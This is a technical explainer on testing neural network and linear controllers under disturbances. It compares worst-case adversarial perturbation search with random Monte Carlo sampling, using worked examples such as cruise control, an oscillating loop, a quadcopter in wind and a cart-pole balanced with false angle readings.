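# Attacking neural network control systems: worst-case perturbation search compared with Monte Carlo sampling of disturbances

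## Random sampling and worst-case search as tests of a learned controller

A neural network controller is a trained network that takes measurements from a physical system and returns the next control action, often many times a second. Researchers have trained such networks to balance poles, walk, drive and issue turn advisories to aircraft. Sensor errors, wind and shifting loads can disturb these systems, so engineers test a controller in simulation under disturbances before relying on it. They choose the disturbances in two main ways. Monte Carlo sampling draws them at random from a fixed distribution, over many runs. Worst-case search uses an optimiser to look for the disturbances, within a stated size limit, that bring the system closest to failure or furthest into it. The two methods can give very different results. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial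 Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) found a sequence of sensor errors that tilted a simulated balancing pole six times as far as a million steps of random errors under the same limit.

### The closed loop and its disturbances

Cruise control is an everyday example. The controller repeatedly measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set and adjusts the throttle. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulated a 1,600 kg car holding 20 m/s (72 km/h) as the road tilts up by 4 degrees. Gravity then pulls the car back with a force of about 1,100 newtons, the speed drops, and the controller opens the throttle from 17% to almost full. The speed error stays under 1 m/s and is gone after 20 seconds. The controller doesn't measure the slope, so it corrects for the hill only through the change in speed. On a 6-degree hill the throttle reaches its limit, and while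 it stays there a larger speed error produces no extra force.

Control engineers call the car the plant. Controller and plant together form a closed loop, which Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other. Three equations describe it:

x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t], w[t])

y[t] = h(x[t], w[t])

u[t] = π(y[t])

The time step is t. The state x contains the information needed to predict the plant's motion (for the car, its speed), and f gives the next state. The function h gives the sensor measurement y. The controller π, called the policy in reinforcement learning, turns the measurement into the control action u. The disturbance w includes all unwanted effects. Wang and colleagues note that a controller that uses the last few measurements also fits this form if the state includes those measurements.

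Disturbances can enter at several places. The hill is a force and acts through f. A speedometer that reads high acts through h and changes only the speed reading that the controller receives. A fault in the throttle motor changes the command between controller and plant. Reaching the hill with the car already slow at the start of the run is a disturbance to the starting condition x[0]. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly sorts deliberate attacks into those on observations, on actions and on the dynamics of the environment. It rates the last as the more realistic risk because it requires no electronic tampering with sensors or controller. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) gives examples from robots and drones, where a changed payload or shaking at a resonant frequency can cause loss of control while the software stays intact.

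When a tester or attacker chooses the disturbance, it becomes a perturbation, and it needs a limit. Without one the exercise is trivial, since a speedometer that can be wrong by 20 m/s defeats any cruise control. The usual limit is

|w[t]| ≤ w_max at every step t.

The definition limits the size of each error but not their total. Every step of a 2,500-step run may contain an error of the maximum size, which is why Wang and colleagues call such perturbations persistent. The definition also includes a constraint that the control loop must satisfy, for instance |x[t]| ≤ x_lim at every step, where x_lim is the largest permitted deviation. Measurements and control actions can have limits too. A single step outside the permitted range counts as a failure.

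A controller can violate a constraint of this kind while its performance score changes little. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a simulated car whose constraint was a speed limit. Under their strongest perturbations, the average task score fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, while the number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per run.

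### Why a loop is a different target from a classifier

Research on these attacks began with image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can change the label given to an image. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the idea to networks that play Atari games from screen images. They shifted every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that most reduced the network's preference for its chosen action. In many cases a shift of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Three months later, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that attacks can be much more complex in this setting than in image classification. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* then studied simulated bodies with continuous actions, including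 a walker and a humanoid.

The complexity comes from the closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the state and the state determines the next measurement. An error at one step therefore alters the input at every later step. In image classification, the next image does not depend on the label the classifier just returned.

Feedback can help the defender. If the speedometer reads 1 m/s too high for a single step, the controller eases the throttle and the car slows a little. The next correct reading shows the lost speed, and the controller restores the throttle. If the fault persists, the car settles at 19 m/s, because Murray and Åström's controller also acts on the running sum of past errors, which drives the *measured* speed to 20 m/s. The speed error lasts as long as the fault does but doesn't grow.

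The timing of errors can undo this protection. Many feedback loops oscillate at a natural frequency after a disturbance, and errors that alternate at that frequency each add to the motion left by earlier ones, as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory, unlike in supervised learning. Åström and Murray write in their textbook that feedback makes a system insensitive to outside disturbances but also brings in sensor noise, and that badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour.

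Testing the network on its own shows little about how it will behave in the closed loop. The system may recover without damage from a false reading that flips an action, but crash after a long series of readings that each shift the action only slightly. Tests should therefore cover the whole sequence w[0], w[1], w[2] and so on, with the plant connected.

### Three claims a test can support

Testing and analysis of a closed loop can back three quite different statements:

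- A failure exists: at least one perturbation sequence within the limit breaks the constraint.
- Failures have probability below p, when disturbances and starting conditions follow a stated distribution.
- No failure exists within the limit: every permitted sequence keeps the constraint.

A single failing sequence proves the first statement, and anyone with the simulator can replay it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call searching for such a sequence falsification. The naive method is to try random sequences until one fails, which they describe as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. A worst-case search therefore scores each run by how close it came to failure. For two aircraft, the score might be the smallest distance between them. An optimiser uses these scores to choose which disturbances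 to try next, so a near miss helps guide the search, even though a pass-or-fail count would record it as a success. The search is still difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the optimiser can easily get stuck in the wrong part of that space.

For that reason, a search that finds no failure does not prove that the controller is safe. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes falsification as useful for finding counterexamples but states that it gives no formal proof of correctness. The Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field lists as an open question how confident one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

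The third statement needs a proof, usually called a certificate, which requires a mathematical model of both network and plant. Wang and colleagues construct their proof by analyzing one pass around the control loop. They start with a range of possible measurements and compute bounds on every action the network can return for them. They then use those bounds and the perturbation limit to work out how large the measurements can become. If the result fits inside the starting range, no permitted sequence of perturbations can push the loop out of that range, however long the run. If it doesn't fit, they widen the range and try again, giving up once the bounds exceed the constraint.

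Bounds of this sort tend to be too wide, so failing to certify a controller doesn't show that it is unsafe. There is often a gap between the largest perturbation limit that someone can certify and the smallest at which a search finds a failure, and nobody knows whether the controller is safe for limits in that gap. A certificate also holds only for the plant model it is based on, so Wang and colleagues add an explicit allowance for modelling error.

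One counterexample refutes the claim that no disturbance within the limit causes a failure. It doesn't refute the claim that failures have probability below one in a million, because the failing sequence may be so particular that random disturbances would almost never produce it. A certificate that no failure exists also implies that the failure probability within the model is zero for every distribution that stays inside the limit. Corso and colleagues add an intermediate task, which is to search for the most likely failure under a model of natural disturbances. An engineer can use the result to judge whether weather or sensor noise could plausibly cause the failure.

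### What N clean runs show

Monte Carlo sampling speaks to the second statement, and the arithmetic is short. Let p be the true probability that a run fails. The chance that one run passes is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

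(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N.

If N = 1,000 runs produce no failures, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the same conditions is below 0.3%. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of passing this test.

Random sampling gives the weakest bounds on failure rate in small physical experiments. Fan and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track while altering the encoded camera image and motion readings that its controller received. The robot left the track in none of 5 runs with random perturbations, but in 17 of 19 runs with perturbations of the same maximum size chosen by their algorithm. The shortcut 3/N is too rough for so few runs, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 45%, so the five random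 runs can't rule out a controller that leaves the track 40% of the time under random perturbations.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very long test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and showing this by the 3/N rule takes 300 million test miles without a crash. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects the estimate to account for this, can reduce the number of test miles needed.

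The bound requires independent runs, so a thousand time steps within one run don't count as a thousand runs. More important, it holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. A thousand clean runs on hills drawn from Dutch roads support no conclusion about the Alps. Sensor errors drawn afresh at every step and an error that drifts slowly in one direction can both stay within the limit w_max but have different distributions, and a controller may cope with the first and fail under the second. An attacker doesn't draw disturbances from the tester's distribution, so the 17 exits in 19 runs don't contradict the same robot's clean runs under random noise.

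### What the adversary has to work with

The adversary is the algorithm that chooses the perturbations, and how much damage it finds depends on the information it has. With white-box access, it can use the network's weights and compute gradients, which give the direction of change in a measurement that changes the action most. With black-box access, it doesn't have the weights and must work from inputs and outputs, or from less. The terms vary somewhat between fields. Corso and colleagues also call a system a black box when it is too complex to reason about explicitly, so a large network can count as one even for an engineer who has all its weights.

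Huang and colleagues compared attacks by adversaries with different levels of access to the target network. In the black-box tests, the adversary had access to the game but not the target network, so it trained a substitute network on the same game, computed perturbations for the substitute and applied them to the target. Attacks worked best when computed with the target's own weights, less well with a substitute trained by the same algorithm as the target, and least well with one trained by a different algorithm. Even this last kind of attack lowered the score significantly in most games.

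The network's weights show how a false reading changes the action, but the action's effect on the state depends on the plant. An adversary without the plant's equations can learn an approximate model from recorded runs. In their simulated tasks, Fan and colleagues used only 20 recorded runs of normal, safe driving or flying per controller to fit a model that predicts the next measurement. They also used some practice runs of their own in the same environment to train a substitute controller and a score that separates the recorded safe states from others. At each time step, the algorithm adjusts the perturbation until the predicted next measurement scores as badly as possible. It passes only the final perturbation to the real controller and never tests other candidates on it.

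On the wheeled robot, this method produced the 17 exits in 19 runs. With the real controller's gradients, it drove the robot off the track in 5 of 5 runs. An older method, which tries only to change the action as much as possible, depended far more on access to the gradients. It succeeded in 5 of 5 runs with them but in only 4 of 10 through the substitute. More inside information did not always help. One attack used the controller's own critic, a second network trained to predict future violations, and forced the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 runs, because the critic's predictions hardly varied within the perturbation limit and its gradient mostly made the robot slow down.

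In simulation, the method of Fan and colleagues did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation limit. In the other three, random noise of the same maximum size did at least as much harm. A worst-case search with a poor model or objective can therefore be a weaker test than random sampling, and a better-informed adversary could do more harm than the search finds.

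## Why a chosen disturbance sequence beats a random one: a linear loop worked by hand

How much an adversary gains over random noise depends on the loop. For a linear loop with a single state variable, the comparison takes only a few lines of algebra. Consider

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + w[t], with |w[t]| ≤ 1 and x[0] = 0.

The number a, between 0 and 1, describes the plant and controller together. If x is the speed error of a car on cruise control, a = 0.5 means that the controller halves the error at every step, and a = 0.99 means that it removes only 1%. When a is close to 1, the effect of a disturbance fades slowly. At a = 0.99, more than a third of a gust's effect on the speed remains after a hundred steps.

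### The sign rule and the peak gain

The first few states are x[1] = w[0], x[2] = a·w[0] + w[1] and x[3] = a²·w[0] + a·w[1] + w[2]. After T steps,

x[T] = w[T−1] + a·w[T−2] + a²·w[T−3] + … + a^(T−1)·w[0].

The state is a weighted sum of past disturbances. Control engineers call the weights 1, a, a², … the impulse response, because a single disturbance of size one produces that sequence of states.

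An adversary who wants x[T] as large as possible can choose each disturbance separately, since no term in the sum affects another. The best choice is +1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. This is the sign rule. Here all the weights are positive, so the worst sequence is a constant push of +1, and the state climbs towards

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1−a).

The limit is 2 for a = 0.5, 10 for a = 0.9 and 100 for a = 0.99. For a = −0.9, the weights alternate in sign, so the worst sequence alternates too and still reaches 10, while a constant push settles at only 0.53.

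The limit 1/(1−a) is the loop's peak gain, the largest deviation that disturbances of size at most one can cause. For any stable linear loop with one disturbance and one output, Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, give the peak gain as the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. They compute it by summing a finite number of terms and bounding the rest from above and below. At a = 0.99, the first 300 terms sum to 95, and the full sum is 100. The textbook chapters *Norms of Signals* prove the continuous-time version by applying the sign rule to the loop, and add that the peak gain is finite exactly when the loop is stable.

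B. V. Bulgakov published on this problem in 1946, studying how disturbances accumulate in oscillating linear systems. *On maximal deviation of linear system* (Zhermolenko, 2012) gives an analytical solution to what control theorists now call Bulgakov's problem. In that solution, the worst disturbance is a relay signal, which jumps between the two ends of its permitted range.

For a linear loop, the sign rule settles whether a perturbation limit w_max is safe. If the peak gain times w_max is at most x_lim, every permitted sequence keeps |x| within x_lim. If the product is larger, the sign rule produces a sequence that breaks the constraint. So there is no gap, as there commonly is with neural networks, between the limits an engineer can certify as safe and those an adversary can exploit.

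### What independent random disturbances do

Suppose instead that a tester draws each w[t] independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Each draw has mean zero and variance 1/3. The variances of independent terms add, with the weights squared, so after a long run the state has variance

(1/3)(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = 1/(3(1−a²)).

The adversary's total is a sum of weights, while the random variance is a sum of squared weights, whose square root grows much more slowly as terms are added. Positive and negative draws mostly cancel. Dividing the peak gain by the standard deviation gives

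ratio = √(3(1+a)/(1−a)).

| a | Peak gain | Standard deviation under uniform noise | Ratio | Steps of constant push to reach half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.32 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.09 | 24.4 | 69 |

Part of this ratio comes from the size of the disturbances, because the adversary always uses the full limit while uniform draws are usually smaller. If the tester flipped a coin for +1 or −1 at each step, the standard deviation would rise by a factor of √3, and the ratio at a = 0.99 would fall from 24 to 14, with the remaining factor of 14 due entirely to the order of the signs.

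A standard deviation describes typical behaviour, and a tester who runs a long simulation hopes to see the rare extremes. Hoeffding's inequality limits that hope. It states that if independent terms have mean zero and each lies in an interval of width r_k, their sum reaches s with probability at most exp(−2s²/Σr_k²). In this loop the terms lie between −a^k and a^k, so r_k = 2a^k and the squared widths add up to at most 4/(1−a²). Hence

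P(x[t] ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s²(1−a²)/2).

For a = 0.99, the adversary reaches s = 50, half the peak, in 69 steps. Under random disturbances, the exponent is −24.9, so the probability of reaching 50 at any given step is below 2 in 10^11. Counting −50 as well doubles that bound, and over a million steps the chance of ever reaching half the peak in either direction is still below 1 in 30,000.

This bound uses only the disturbances' limits, zero mean and independence, so it also covers the coin flips. A sharper version for uniform draws, which also uses their variance of 1/3, shows that a million-step run stays below 25 with a probability above 98%. The worst sequence therefore goes at least four times as far as nearly every such run does at its most extreme. Wang and colleagues' factor of six on the balancing pole comes from the same kind of comparison, and this simple loop shows that a factor of that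 size can arise without a neural network.

In a well-damped loop, a chosen disturbance sequence is only mildly worse than a random one. At a = 0.5, the magnitude of the state under random disturbances exceeds half the peak at about 13% of steps, so a few hundred random steps would give an engineer a fair idea of the worst case.

### Random disturbances that last

Everything so far depends on fresh draws at every step. Wind, road slope and sensor bias don't behave that way. Suppose that at each step the previous disturbance persists with probability c, and otherwise the tester draws a new uniform one. The sizes have the same distribution as before, but the disturbance now lasts for 1/(1−c) steps on average. The standard deviation of the state becomes

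√((1+ac)/(3(1−a²)(1−ac))).

At a = 0.99, the standard deviation is 4.1 for disturbances drawn anew at each step, 17 for those that last ten steps on average and 41 for those that last a hundred. The ratio of peak gain to standard deviation drops from 24 to 5.9 and then to 2.5. If one random value is held for the whole run, the ratio is √3.

For a slow loop, then, independent noise is close to the mildest random test possible within the disturbance limit. Holding each draw for longer recovers most of the difference from the worst case without an optimiser. But this works because the worst sequence for this loop is a constant push, and other loops need a different kind of persistence.

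### Loops that oscillate

A loop that swings back and forth after a disturbance needs two past states to describe it. Take

x[t+1] = 1.883·x[t] − 0.980·x[t−1] + w[t].

After a single push, x oscillates with a period of 20 steps, and its amplitude shrinks by 1% per step. The weights on past disturbances change sign every half period, so by the sign rule the worst sequence is a square wave at the loop's own frequency, with +1 for ten steps, −1 for the next ten, and so on.

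The peak gain is 205. A constant push of +1, the worst choice in the earlier loop, produces a response that settles at 10.3 in this one. A sine wave of amplitude 1 at the resonant frequency produces a response that reaches 163. Uniform independent noise gives a standard deviation of 9.4. The ratio of peak gain to standard deviation is therefore 22, nearly the same as in the non-oscillating loop with the same rate of decay.

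The sine wave produces a response about π/4, or 0.785, times as large as the square wave does. A square wave of height one contains a sine wave of height 4/π at the same frequency, and a lightly damped loop responds almost only to that component.

Andrievsky, in *Computation of the Excitability Index for Linear Oscillators*, derives this for a mass on a damped spring. He starts from a rule that needs no timetable: always push with full force in the direction in which the mass is moving. Such a force adds energy at every moment. In steady motion the rule produces a square wave at the oscillator's natural frequency, and Andrievsky then uses the maximum principle, a standard tool of optimal control, to show that no other force within the limit does better in the long run. With γ the largest force per unit mass and ω₀ the undamped frequency, the amplitude is

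(γ/ω₀²)·(1+σ)/(1−σ),

where σ is the fraction of a swing that survives to the next half-period. With a damping ratio of 5%, σ is 0.85 and the square wave drives the mass 12.7 times as far as a constant force of the same size would hold it. The best sine wave drives it 10.0 times as far. If σ is small, because the damping is strong, the factor falls towards one and timing hardly matters.

Unlike in the slow loop, lasting disturbances reduce the spread of the output here. A random value held for the whole run gives a standard deviation of only 6, less than fresh noise does, because the oscillating loop responds weakly to a steady force. The spread depends mainly on how much of the noise lies near the resonance. *Norms of Signals* gives the mean square of the output as the integral, over all frequencies, of the noise power times the squared gain of the loop. Correlation in time closes the gap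 between random and chosen disturbances only if it concentrates the noise at the frequencies where the loop responds most.

Physical limits on the disturbance can also close the gap by ruling out the adversary's best sequence. The same chapters compare two controllers for one plant. After a step input, both loops have about the same peak output. Under the worst input of size at most one, the second controller's peak is about three times the first's. When the input also can't change by more than one unit per unit of time, the two worst-case peaks are again about the same. A search that lets a gust reverse instantly can therefore find a weakness that no real wind would expose.

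### A check on random linear systems

*Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) compared adversaries with random noise on 11 randomly generated linear systems, each with four state variables and two disturbance inputs. Each combination of controller and disturbance ran for 200 steps from 10 starting conditions. The score was a quadratic cost, the sum of squared states and squared control actions, averaged over the run.

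Their adversary knows the equations of the plant but not those of the controller. It can only watch the actions that the controller takes, and it learns during a single run. Each disturbance is a weighted sum of the controller's last few actions, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It applies the current weights to the recent actions, which gives the next disturbance, and observes the controller's response and the cost.
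2. It uses the plant model to calculate what the latest cost would have been under any other choice of weights, if the controller had still taken the actions on record. The answer is a quadratic function of the weights.
3. It adds this function to those from all earlier steps, together with a small random term that keeps the choice of weights from jumping about in response to each new observation.
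4. It finds the weights that maximise the total within the size limit and uses them for the next disturbance.

Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is a trust region problem, for which algorithms can find the global maximum efficiently. Under other limits, the function normally has many local maxima that are not the global one. Ghai and colleagues prove that the adversary's total shortfall against the best fixed set of weights, chosen with hindsight, grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, so the shortfall per step goes to zero. The guarantee covers only disturbances of this weighted-sum form and those it can approximate, so a more sophisticated adversary might do more harm.

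The tests covered three controllers. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard design, minimises a quadratic cost. The adaptive controller adjusts itself during the run. The H-infinity controller minimises the worst amplification from disturbance to output, and its theory also gives a matching adversary, which is the opponent in a game that both sides play optimally. In the table, 1 marks the most harmful disturbance against each controller.

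| Disturbance | Against LQR | Against the adaptive controller | Against H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adversary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H-infinity adversary | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Random directions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The random-direction test used full-size disturbances at every step, so its low score is due to direction and timing alone. Gaussian noise had a slightly larger average size than the others, which gave it an advantage. Ghai and colleagues tuned the sine waves' frequencies somewhat, but for the plant without its controller, and feedback changes the frequency at which a system resonates. That may be why the sine waves' scores fall well below the single oscillator's π/4 (a ratio of deviations, equivalent to about 0.62 as a ratio of squared costs).

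In the scalar loop, the mean squared state is 1/(1−a²) under coin-flip disturbances and approaches 1/(1−a)² under a constant push. The ratio of the first to the second is (1−a)/(1+a), which equals one third at a = 0.5. The score of 0.33 against LQR is therefore what we would expect from a well-damped loop with a short memory. The match is only rough, because the real systems have more states and the adversary can also gain by choosing between the two inputs. All three kinds of non-adversarial disturbance score higher against the H-infinity controller than against LQR, which fits the same explanation because a design that suppresses the worst case leaves the adversary less to exploit.

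The online adversary's narrow lead over the H-infinity one should be treated with some caution. Ghai and colleagues implemented the online adversary as a learned correction to the H-infinity disturbance, so the two were bound to score alike. The larger gap between either of them and the random tests doesn't depend on this choice.

The second experiment put wind on a simulated quadcopter. The algorithm used a linear model of the drone near hover, fitted to simulator data, and could change the three wind components every quarter of a second, which kept gusts below 2 Hz. Steady updrafts and downdrafts were clearly the best strategy for large disturbances. Against the simulator's built-in controller, the fixed H-infinity adversary did nearly as well as the online one. Against PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, plain gradient ascent did poorly and the fixed adversary lost much of its effect because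 the autopilot adapted to it, while the online adversary changed its wind and stayed effective.

None of these controllers is a neural network, and the score is an accumulated cost, not a peak. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, distinguish a loop's peak gain, determined by the sum of absolute weights, from its root-mean-square gain, determined by the H-infinity norm. *Norms of Signals* describes an electronic filter that never raises the root-mean-square value of its input but has a peak gain greater than one, so a suitable input within the permitted voltage range drives its amplifier into saturation. A tester who cares about a constraint should therefore have the adversary maximise the peak instead of the cost.

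### When the controller is not linear

In a linear loop the weights are fixed, so an adversary can work out the worst sequence before the run. A neural controller responds more strongly to some measurements than others, so the effect of a disturbance depends on the state when it arrives, and thus on all the other disturbances.

A controller with a limited actuator is enough to show the consequences. Let the plant be

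x[t+1] = 1.1·x[t] + u[t] + w[t],

which drifts away from zero if left alone. The controller applies u = −0.6·x but cannot push harder than 1.5. As long as |x| stays below 2.5, the loop behaves exactly like the scalar loop with a = 0.5, and its peak gain is 2. With a perturbation limit of 1.2, a constant push brings the state to 2.4 and no further. With a limit of 1.3, the linear formula predicts 2.6, but the state passes 2.5 on the fifth step, the actuator runs out of force, and from there the deviation grows without bound. It passes 10 at step 34.

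Random testing would almost certainly miss this runaway. Under independent uniform disturbances with the limit of 1.3, the chance that the state is beyond 2.5 at a given step is less than one in ten million. Even then the loop normally recovers, because the runaway requires a sustained push. Random tests were informative in the linear loop at a = 0.5 because its memory was short, but the same short memory here does not show how the loop behaves just beyond the linear range.

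One way to attack a neural loop is to approximate it by a linear one and apply the sign rule. Wang and colleagues did this for their pole-balancing network. They split its output into a linear part and a remainder, computed the impulse response using the linear part, and set each perturbation to the sign of its weight. They note that the result is not optimal, because it ignores the remainder. In the example above, the approximation would have been good enough, since the constant push that is worst for the linear loop also starts the runaway. If the network's response changes a lot over the range the state visits, the signs can be wrong.

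The alternative is to compute the weights along the actual run and keep correcting them. With one state variable, let g[s] be the slope of the next state with respect to the current one at step s, including the controller's reaction. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in w[t] on the final state is

g[t+1]·g[t+2]·…·g[T−1].

In the linear loop, every slope equals a, and their product is the weight a^(T−1−t). With the limited actuator, the slope is 0.5 when |x| is below 2.5 and 1.1 when it is above, so an early disturbance can fade in one run and grow in another. With several state variables, the slopes become matrices that combine the derivatives of the plant and the network.

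A gradient search starts with a disturbance sequence, simulates the run, and computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. It then moves each disturbance a little in the direction that increases the harm, clips any value that exceeds the perturbation limit, and simulates again. On a linear loop with the final state as its target, one sufficiently large step followed by clipping gives the sign-rule sequence. On a nonlinear loop, the derivatives change after each step, so the search has to repeat the process many times. It also needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model of one. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need the derivatives because it learns through trial and error in the simulator.

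The search can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the sequence makes things worse for the controller but a very different sequence would. Suppose the limited actuator could push with a force of 3 against negative deviations but still only 1.5 against positive ones. If the search aims for the largest |x| and starts with slightly negative disturbances, it will move them all to −1.3, bring the state to nearly −2.6 and stop. Changing any single disturbance would reduce the deviation, yet a constant push in the positive direction would make the state grow without limit. Starting the search from several different sequences lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

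### Perturbations that take account of the task

In *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) isolate how much an adversary gains from knowing the control task. Their controllers plan using a mathematical model and an outside forecast, and the adversary alters only the forecast. In the main example, a battery operator uses predicted electricity demand to decide how much to charge or discharge each hour. The cost function penalises heavy use of the battery and departures from a half-full charge.

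The limit δ applies to the whole sequence of errors (the square root of the sum of their squares), not to each hour separately. If each error were limited separately, the worst sequence would use the full size at every step, and the adversary would choose only the signs. With a limit on the total, the adversary has to concentrate the error in the hours where it has the most effect. Because the worst disturbance depends on the type of limit, Tkachenko, Balandin and Ryabikova, in *The problems of the worst-case disturbances acting on multi-mass elastic system*, derive separate ones for mechanical structures under limits on amplitude, energy and impulse.

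For a linear plant and quadratic cost, Li and colleagues show that a forecast error e adds a cost of eᵀΨe, where the matrix Ψ depends on the plant and the cost but not on the actual demand or the initial charge. The worst error of length δ points along the eigenvector of Ψ with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and adds δ²λ₁. An adversary who knows nothing about the task has no reason to prefer any direction, so its best attack is a random one, which on average adds δ² times the mean eigenvalue.

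With the paper's experimental parameters, λ₁ is about 1,030 and the mean eigenvalue about 25 for a synthetic series of 50 steps. For the electricity task of 120 hourly steps, they are about 5,900 and 60. An error chosen with knowledge of the task therefore does about 40 times the average damage of a random one in the shorter task, and about 100 times in the longer one. The difference again comes from memory, since the planner fixes a full schedule in advance and the battery adds up every error in it. Random errors cancel, as they do in the scalar loop, while the worst forecast error keeps the same sign throughout and is largest at the start.

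On real demand data from the eastern United States, the task-aware perturbation raised the cost by an average of 85%, 1,000% and 8,500% at limits of 2, 7 and 20. The increases grow with the square of the limit, as the formula implies. A random perturbation at the largest limit would add about 90%, estimated from the ratio of eigenvalues.

An adversary also has to decide which harm to cause. When Li and colleagues targeted the largest single control action, the perturbation changed only a short stretch of the forecast, around the time of the original peak action, and raised that peak by 53% at the largest limit. When they targeted the total amount of charging and discharging, the perturbation changed nearly every hour of the forecast and raised the total by 12%. Neither attack raised the cost nearly as much as the attack designed to raise it, so an operator who monitored only the cost could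 overlook them.

These targets had no eigenvector formula, so Li and colleagues differentiated through the solution of the controller's planning problem and took one step along the gradient. This method would have failed on the cost itself, because the added cost is at its minimum when the forecast is correct, and the gradient there is zero. A gradient search started from the undisturbed forecast would return it unchanged, however vulnerable the controller was.

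## Balancing a pole with false angle readings

Wang and colleagues used the sign rule on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, although the network isn't linear. They also computed an upper bound on the tilt that any sequence of errors within the limit can cause. Together the two results show roughly where the worst case lies and how far short of it a random test can fall.

### The cart, the pole and the network

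The cart has a mass of 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg. Every 0.02 seconds the network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and returns a force that pushes the cart left or right. Without control, a small tilt doubles about every nine steps, or 0.18 seconds.

The network has three layers, with 16 ReLU units in each hidden layer. ReLUs pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, so the force is a piecewise linear function of the readings. Wang and colleagues trained the network for two million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Many networks with a perfect score in training became unstable in longer simulations, so the team changed the reward to penalise large deviations and large forces.

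The adversary can falsify only the angle reading, so the other three measurements stay correct. The constraint applies to the true angle of the pole. The main experiment replaces the equations of the cart and pole with a linear approximation around the upright position. This adds almost no error at the angles involved, since at half a degree the sine of an angle differs from the angle itself by about one part in 80,000. Nearly all the nonlinearity in the loop therefore comes from the network.

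Reading errors and tilts are both measured in units of 0.014°, the largest reading error for which an older method, based on the network's steepest slope, could bound the tilt. Wang and colleagues call the perturbation limit in these units the attack level.

### Computing the false readings

The attack starts by splitting the network's output into a linear part and a remainder:

π(y) = K₀·y + π₀(y).

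K₀ contains four numbers, one for each measurement. The attack computes them with a bounding tool developed for image classifiers. Over a given range of readings, the tool finds one linear function that stays below the network's output and another that stays above it, and K₀ is the average of their slopes. The attack does not use the network's own slopes at the upright position because some networks have no well-defined slope there.

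An unstable plant makes this split necessary. Without a controller, the response to a single push grows for ever, and the sum of the weights in the sign rule would be infinite. With K₀ in the loop and the remainder left out, the state follows

x[t+1] = (A + B·K₀)·x[t] + B·k·w[t],

where the matrices A and B describe the cart and pole, w is the error in the angle reading, and k is the entry of K₀ that multiplies the angle. An error of size w thus acts like an unwanted push of k·w on the cart. The pole's motion after one such push gives the weights for the sign rule, which then fixes all 2,500 errors.

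The adversary needs the plant's equations and the network's weights, but no measurements during the attack, because it computes the whole 50-second sequence in advance. It doesn't test any sequences on the loop. Computing the attack takes as much computation as simulating one impulse response.

A constant error would do little here, although it was the worst choice for the slow loop in the previous section. A pole can lean steadily only if the cart keeps accelerating. If the angle reading is always slightly too high, the cart rolls to one side until the network's response to the cart's position cancels its response to the false angle, and then the pole stands upright again. The positive and negative weights therefore add up to zero, and the worst sequence must change sign. Wang and colleagues report that their sequence excites the resonance of the closed loop, which random errors usually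 do not.

### A million random steps against 2,500 chosen ones

The detailed comparison is at attack level 5, where the angle reading may be wrong by up to 0.07° at any step.

| Quantity at attack level 5 | Units | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted reading error | 5 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation of the tilt, random errors | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Largest tilt in a million random steps | 5.2 | 0.073 |
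| Largest tilt under the computed sequence | 31.4 | 0.44 |

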